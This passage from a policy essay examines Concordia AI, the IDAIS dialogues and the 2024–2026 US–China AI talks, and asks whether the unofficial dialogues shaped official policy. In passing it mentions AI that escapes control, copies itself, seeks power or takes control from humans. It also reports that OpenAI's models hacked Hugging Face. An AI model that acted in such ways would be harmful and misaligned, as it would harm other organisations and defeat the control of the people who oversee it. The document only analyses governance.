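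Colville also claims that the Party's aims restrict what Chinese scientists and companies can do, whatever they believe. Concordia AI's own research partly supports this. The 2024 edition quotes an essay in which the science minister, Yin Hejun, called AI central to competition between great powers and endorsed the slogan that "development is the greatest security". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise judged that AI safety had become a possible policy priority in China but ranked below economic growth. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #24* that, late in 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of advanced AI, but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

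Concordia AI can therefore reply that it never hid the difference between frontier safety and "content security", its term for control of what models produce. But the term is mild, and a foreign reader could easily take it to mean filtering out abuse and fraud. Concordia AI's 2024 explanation of *anquan* covers accidents, misuse and attacks on AI systems, but omits political control.

A better reply is that rules written for censorship can serve other purposes. Zhou, Ng and Tse pointed out that China's rules place burdens on developers that few other countries do, and let regulators practise with tools they could later apply to frontier risks. An American regulator that wanted to hold back a dangerous model might have to build such a system from scratch.

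Official language has also changed since Colville wrote. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that rapidly improving AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers took the warning as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down.

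Tse's claim is accurate in a narrower form than the *Time* headline. Some Chinese officials and many Chinese researchers take catastrophic risk seriously. But at least up to 2025, the rules that bind Chinese companies mostly addressed other issues.

### The risk framework, the monitoring platform and the forums

Concordia AI has also tried to change practice inside China. In July 2025, it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing the dangers of advanced systems. The laboratory also published results from its own risk evaluations. Chinese companies had been slow to produce anything similar. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises developers made in 2024, had fulfilled them, and that compliance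 elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese commitments in 2025.

The framework is not binding, but the laboratory that co-wrote it is well placed to spread it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs what appears to be the official standards group for AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to recognise each other's test results. If the framework ever becomes a national standard, it will most likely be through this group. The group could also add frontier risks to a system built for policing content.

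The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is Concordia AI's attempt to evaluate models independently. It turns test results into risk indices, which the company tracks over time and compares with thresholds. The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

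That result is alarming, but the company had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so some of the jump may come from new tests or new scoring. Comparing old and new models on both versions would show how much.

Concordia AI presented the new version on 19 July 2026 at its forum during the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. It had also held a forum there in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that the 2026 forum brought together more than 20 experts and policymakers to discuss risk monitoring, emergency plans for AI agents that escape control, and risk management around the world. The speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who have all taken part in SAIF's dialogues, as well as Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations and the American scholar Alondra Nelson. Xi attended WAIC that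 year for the first time. A forum at WAIC brings safety specialists close to the centre of Chinese AI policy, but the government controls the event.

The company's staff also take part in international scientific work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng among its contributors. Tse, then also a GovAI affiliate, contributed to the April 2025 conference in Singapore that produced the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for safety research. Tse signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement three months later.

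### Money and independence

Concordia AI also states, in its 2024 disclosure denying government funding, that its consulting clients' payments were unrelated to the report. It doesn't name the clients or say how much they paid. This omission matters more now that the company scores AI models, because readers can't tell whether it has taken money from any of the developers it evaluates.

Chinese law helps explain why Concordia AI is a business rather than a foreign-funded charity. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through that partner's bank account. Since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, described independent safety researchers in China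 as having "basically no money". Corvino argued that the rules favour people inside established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on finding customers. Consulting lets Concordia AI avoid some of the disadvantage the rules create for outsiders, but it has to find clients.

Concordia AI has documented links with the state. It wrote the risk framework with a state-backed laboratory and holds its forum at a state-backed conference. It also holds an expert post on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. Ordinary work on AI policy in Beijing would produce the same links, and neither Colville nor EconoTimes offers evidence that officials approve Concordia AI's reports or tell it what to say to foreigners.

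Concordia AI's publications are a better test of its independence, and they raise issues that a simple mouthpiece would mostly have avoided. It has written that China's leaders paid little attention to frontier safety, that DeepSeek's safety measures were lacking and that corporate governance was largely a "black box". In September 2026, when open-weight models were central to China's AI industry, it published an article on whether releasing the country's best models was safe.

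These criticisms all concern whether China does enough about safety. The 2024 edition does not discuss the separate question of whether the Party should decide what a model may say about Taiwan. It also leaves out military AI, saying only that it focuses on non-military risks. That choice need not reflect pressure from Beijing, since Guest, Aird and Heide also advised organisers of dialogues to spend little time on military uses. But a company in Beijing could hardly publish a frank attack on political censorship even if it wanted to, so the report is a better guide to Chinese safety research than to the Party's use of AI.

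### The 2026 visit to the United States

In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) describes the visit in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, citing a Politico report of 18 November. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in a private AI conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not answer Politico's questions.

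The visit reached staff of leading Western laboratories, who have been largely missing from SAIF's signatory lists. It also came at an awkward time, because by November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into that use.

Tse and Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in the development of more powerful systems. A slowdown was a much more ambitious subject than the standards and research funding that the company had proposed governments discuss in 2023. According to Ng, the American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI could tell them what Chinese researchers thought, but it had no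 authority to speak for the Chinese government.

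## Official US–China talks, 2024 to 2026, and what the organisers can claim

Only officials could answer the question that American researchers put to Ng, and by the autumn of 2026 officials from both countries were discussing AI again. Diplomats and security officials had first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, for talks that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to in November 2023. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. However, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

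### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) noted that the governments had announced few details. Later that month, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Washington wanted them to cover cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

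Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent said the US had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

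Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments published almost identical announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the safety researchers' term for machines far more capable than people. Both governments said the countries would use the forum to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

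It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a coming dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

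Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave an interview the next day, and the Reuters report of it, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers military AI, chips and trade but does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so officials may have met without publicity, but these accounts do not show that they did.

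Bessent said that at the leaders' meeting both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." If Beijing interprets this the same way, the agreement extends the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is more general, reporting that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

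Neither government agreed to slow down. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Even the incident channel is mostly undefined. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

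### What would count as influence

The incident channel resembles proposals from SAIF's dialogues. The Venice statement had proposed that states coordinate their response to AI emergencies, and the London statement had proposed that they share signs of AI-enabled attacks. But many people are making similar proposals, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced the channel.

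The best evidence is testimony from officials who have nothing to gain by giving it. Pugwash has some, because people who negotiated the arms treaties credited it directly. Matching text is good evidence only when the wording is not already common in the field. Someone who attended an unofficial dialogue and also advised a government could have carried ideas in either direction. Timing is the weakest evidence. The London dialogue ended a month before the Beijing summit, but Anthropic also released its Mythos model that April, and Chow reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had heightened concern at high levels in both countries.

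Xi's call at the White House to keep AI "always under human control" is weak evidence that the IDAIS dialogues influenced China. Roytburg observes that it echoed speeches to the UN Security Council the day before, and one of the speakers was Bengio, who had signed all four of the published IDAIS lists. But a set of ethical norms that China issued in September 2021, two years before the Ditchley dialogue, already said that AI must always remain under human control. Xue Lan, who chaired the government's expert committee that wrote those norms, joined the IDAIS dialogues in 2024. On this point, China's official position may have influenced the dialogues more than the reverse.

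It is hard to credit SAIF with the incident channel. By Bessent's account, the American side proposed it, and SAIF has reported no meetings with officials it identifies as American. Any influence would have had to go through Washington, where SAIF's access is least visible. Western participants such as Bengio and Russell have their own contacts there, but without testimony from someone at the Treasury, a link between the IDAIS proposals and the channel is only plausible.

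### Ya-Qin Zhang's testimony

The most direct claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, who has said that governments, including China's, used IDAIS texts. He is in a good position to know, because he helped convene the dialogues. The scientists took the dialogues' statements to senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and he has probably heard something about what happened to them afterwards.

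But Zhang co-founded the series and shares in its reputation, so his praise is more like a Pugwash organiser's praise of Pugwash than a treaty negotiator's. The word "used" is also very broad. It could describe an official attaching the Beijing statement to a briefing note or copying a sentence from it into a regulation, and only the regulation would change what a developer has to do.

His statement makes it more likely that Chinese officials read the texts and found them convenient. IDAIS's own reports of the presentations also support this. A stronger claim would require Zhang or an official to name a document and the passage in it that came from a dialogue. Naming them would not break the rule against revealing who said what, because both texts would be public.

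### Tracing the red lines

The red lines of March 2024 offer the best chance of finding such a passage, because they are specific and the scientists presented them to Chinese officials during the same visit. They can be compared with the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published on 9 September 2024. The framework warns that AI might in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Someone who read only these two texts might well conclude that the committee had borrowed from the scientists.

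The same committee's February 2024 standard on generative AI makes that much less likely, because it was issued a month before the Beijing dialogue. The standard warned of AI that can deceive, replicate itself or modify itself, and of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Those warnings cover every subject of the red lines except power-seeking. The only earlier IDAIS statement, from Ditchley, was too general to have supplied the list. More likely, the committee and the scientists both drew on international research that already discussed these dangers.

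| Proposed link | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Chinese officials received the red lines in March 2024 | IDAIS reports the presentation but names no official | Documented, though only by the organisers |
| Those officials passed them to the standards committee | No published document shows this | Unsupported |
| The Framework took its warning about power-seeking from the Beijing statement | The February standard lacks it, and the Framework has it six months after the dialogue | Plausible |
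| The Framework took its warnings about self-replication and weapons from the statement | The committee had published similar warnings before the dialogue | Unsupported |
| China turned the red lines into prohibitions | The Framework treats the dangers as risks to manage, and is not binding | Unsupported |
| The dialogues encouraged China's later emphasis on loss of control | The subject became more prominent in 2025, when staff of a state institute also signed an IDAIS statement | Plausible |

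The organisers' best case is therefore the warning about power-seeking, but the evidence is weak. The idea had been common in English-language writing on AI risk for more than a decade, so a Chinese drafter could have found it in many places. A committee member's recollection, or a draft with dated changes, could show whether it came from the organisers' work.

It is harder to judge whether the dialogues influenced the Framework's emphasis on loss of control. A second version of the Framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Shanghai dialogue had dealt with the same subject two months earlier, and two CAICT officials had signed its statement. But two months is a short time to change a document that several state bodies must approve. If people from the dialogues affected the second version, they more likely did so through earlier contacts,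 or through work such as the risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The scientists wanted a red line against developers ever building a system that could copy itself without human approval. The committee listed such a system as a risk that might appear one day, which does not forbid anyone to build it.

### Other causes of the 2026 talks

Security incidents explain much of the timing. In the summer of 2026, after Mythos, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Bessent referred to that attack when he described the planned hotline. He wanted the two countries to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). The London statement had also warned about non-state actors, but security officials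 commonly use that term, and Bessent had little need for scientists to tell him that AI models could break into a company when an American company's models had just done so.

The leaders also had reasons that had little to do with safety. Roytburg lists looser chip export controls among Xi's main requests in September. Beijing could use the language of human control to appear responsible while Trump was rejecting any "globalist scheme" to govern AI. In July, China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump was pursuing trade deals, and the AI session was part of the trade talks. The governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Rival governments have long used hotlines, and officials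 may simply have extended the practice to AI.

Other unofficial channels were also active. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, four years before Ditchley. Fu Ying, who later joined IDAIS, led the Chinese side. Edelman has written about the series. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. Those meetings included Western companies that SAIF's early dialogues did not. Brookings was still active in October 2026, when it hosted the discussion that China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes.

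The agreement in Shenzhen is easier to connect with the Brookings series than with SAIF or Concordia AI, because it concerns military decisions, which both organisations have mostly left aside. Credit is even harder to assign because Fu Ying attended both series. If she passed an idea to a former colleague in the foreign ministry, she might not know which meeting it came from.

### Ideas ready for use

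The organisers can reply that this is the wrong test, because dialogue prepares ideas and contacts for when governments want them and doesn't have to persuade them to talk. A security incident can make officials want an agreement, but they still have to work out what it should contain. On this view, Mythos and the Hugging Face attack created the demand that the dialogues had prepared for, so they and the dialogues can both be part of the explanation.

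The reply is a good one, and the events of 2026 partly fit it. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published an article on what the November round would discuss, which Wallstreetcn reproduced as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A source close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Officials with so little time would benefit from work others had already done. The article also says that its author had spoken with core participants in Track II dialogue between China and the US.

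This shows contact between Track II participants and an outlet close to the Chinese state, but not that the participants influenced the talks, and the article does not say which dialogue they belonged to. The article is more useful for the agenda it describes. Negotiators would need to define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. They would also have to agree which incidents a country must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. The article's remaining proposal was to involve more countries in the discussion.

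SAIF has worked on several of these questions. Participants in the Venice dialogue discussed early-warning thresholds, the London statement called for capability thresholds, and SAIF is researching standards for reporting incidents. If the governments adopt a definition with the same structure as one of these texts, especially one that repeats an unusual choice of threshold, that would be far better evidence than any so far. If they write a definition from scratch, the preparation argument will look weaker, because the dialogues were meant to prepare for this kind of moment.

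Preparation also helps only if the right officials know where to find it. Bessent and He lead the talks as the heads of their trade delegations, while the officials and former officials in SAIF's dialogues come mostly from diplomacy, technology policy and standards. Someone would have to pass a proposal from them to the negotiators. Concordia AI's staff, who brief foreign companies and sit on a Chinese industry committee, could help do this, but no public document shows that they have.

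The organisers can fairly claim that they published relevant proposals before the governments met, and that they kept senior scientists from both countries in touch during the two years between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit. This is a smaller claim than having caused the talks. Zhang's testimony supports a somewhat larger one, that Chinese officials found the texts useful.

### The case for engagement in 2026

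Some support for official talks in 2026 came from people unconnected to either organisation, for reasons the organisers might not welcome. Jeannette Chu, who was an American diplomat in China for many years and worked on export controls, told an audience in San Francisco in July that talking was "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". According to Chow, she argued that dialogue lets Washington see what China is building and where it is failing. A country that cut itself off could no longer understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

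Chu's case for talks as a way to gather intelligence could persuade hawks who don't care about cooperation. But a Chinese security official might cite the same argument as a reason to keep scientists at home. Unofficial dialogues depend on participants believing that the other side has come to solve a shared problem, and that is harder to believe when a prominent supporter describes talks this way.

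Others wanted the talks to go further. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that they should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to what the London signatories had asked for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, but California could try out arrangements first and build trust. State law could apply to the many American laboratories based there, though a state cannot negotiate a treaty with China.

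Trump objected to the very idea of shared rules. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote on the day he received Xi, referring to the Justice Department. Bessent, who was in charge of the American side of the dialogue, was willing to talk but had little trust in China's restraint. After Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is close to the view Tse had attacked in *Time*.

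Pakistan's representative at the Security Council raised a different worry, that rich countries would use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, and Roytburg reads the remark as a criticism of American chip controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, doubted that early progress would come on AI. He told Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the US and Chinese governments might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.
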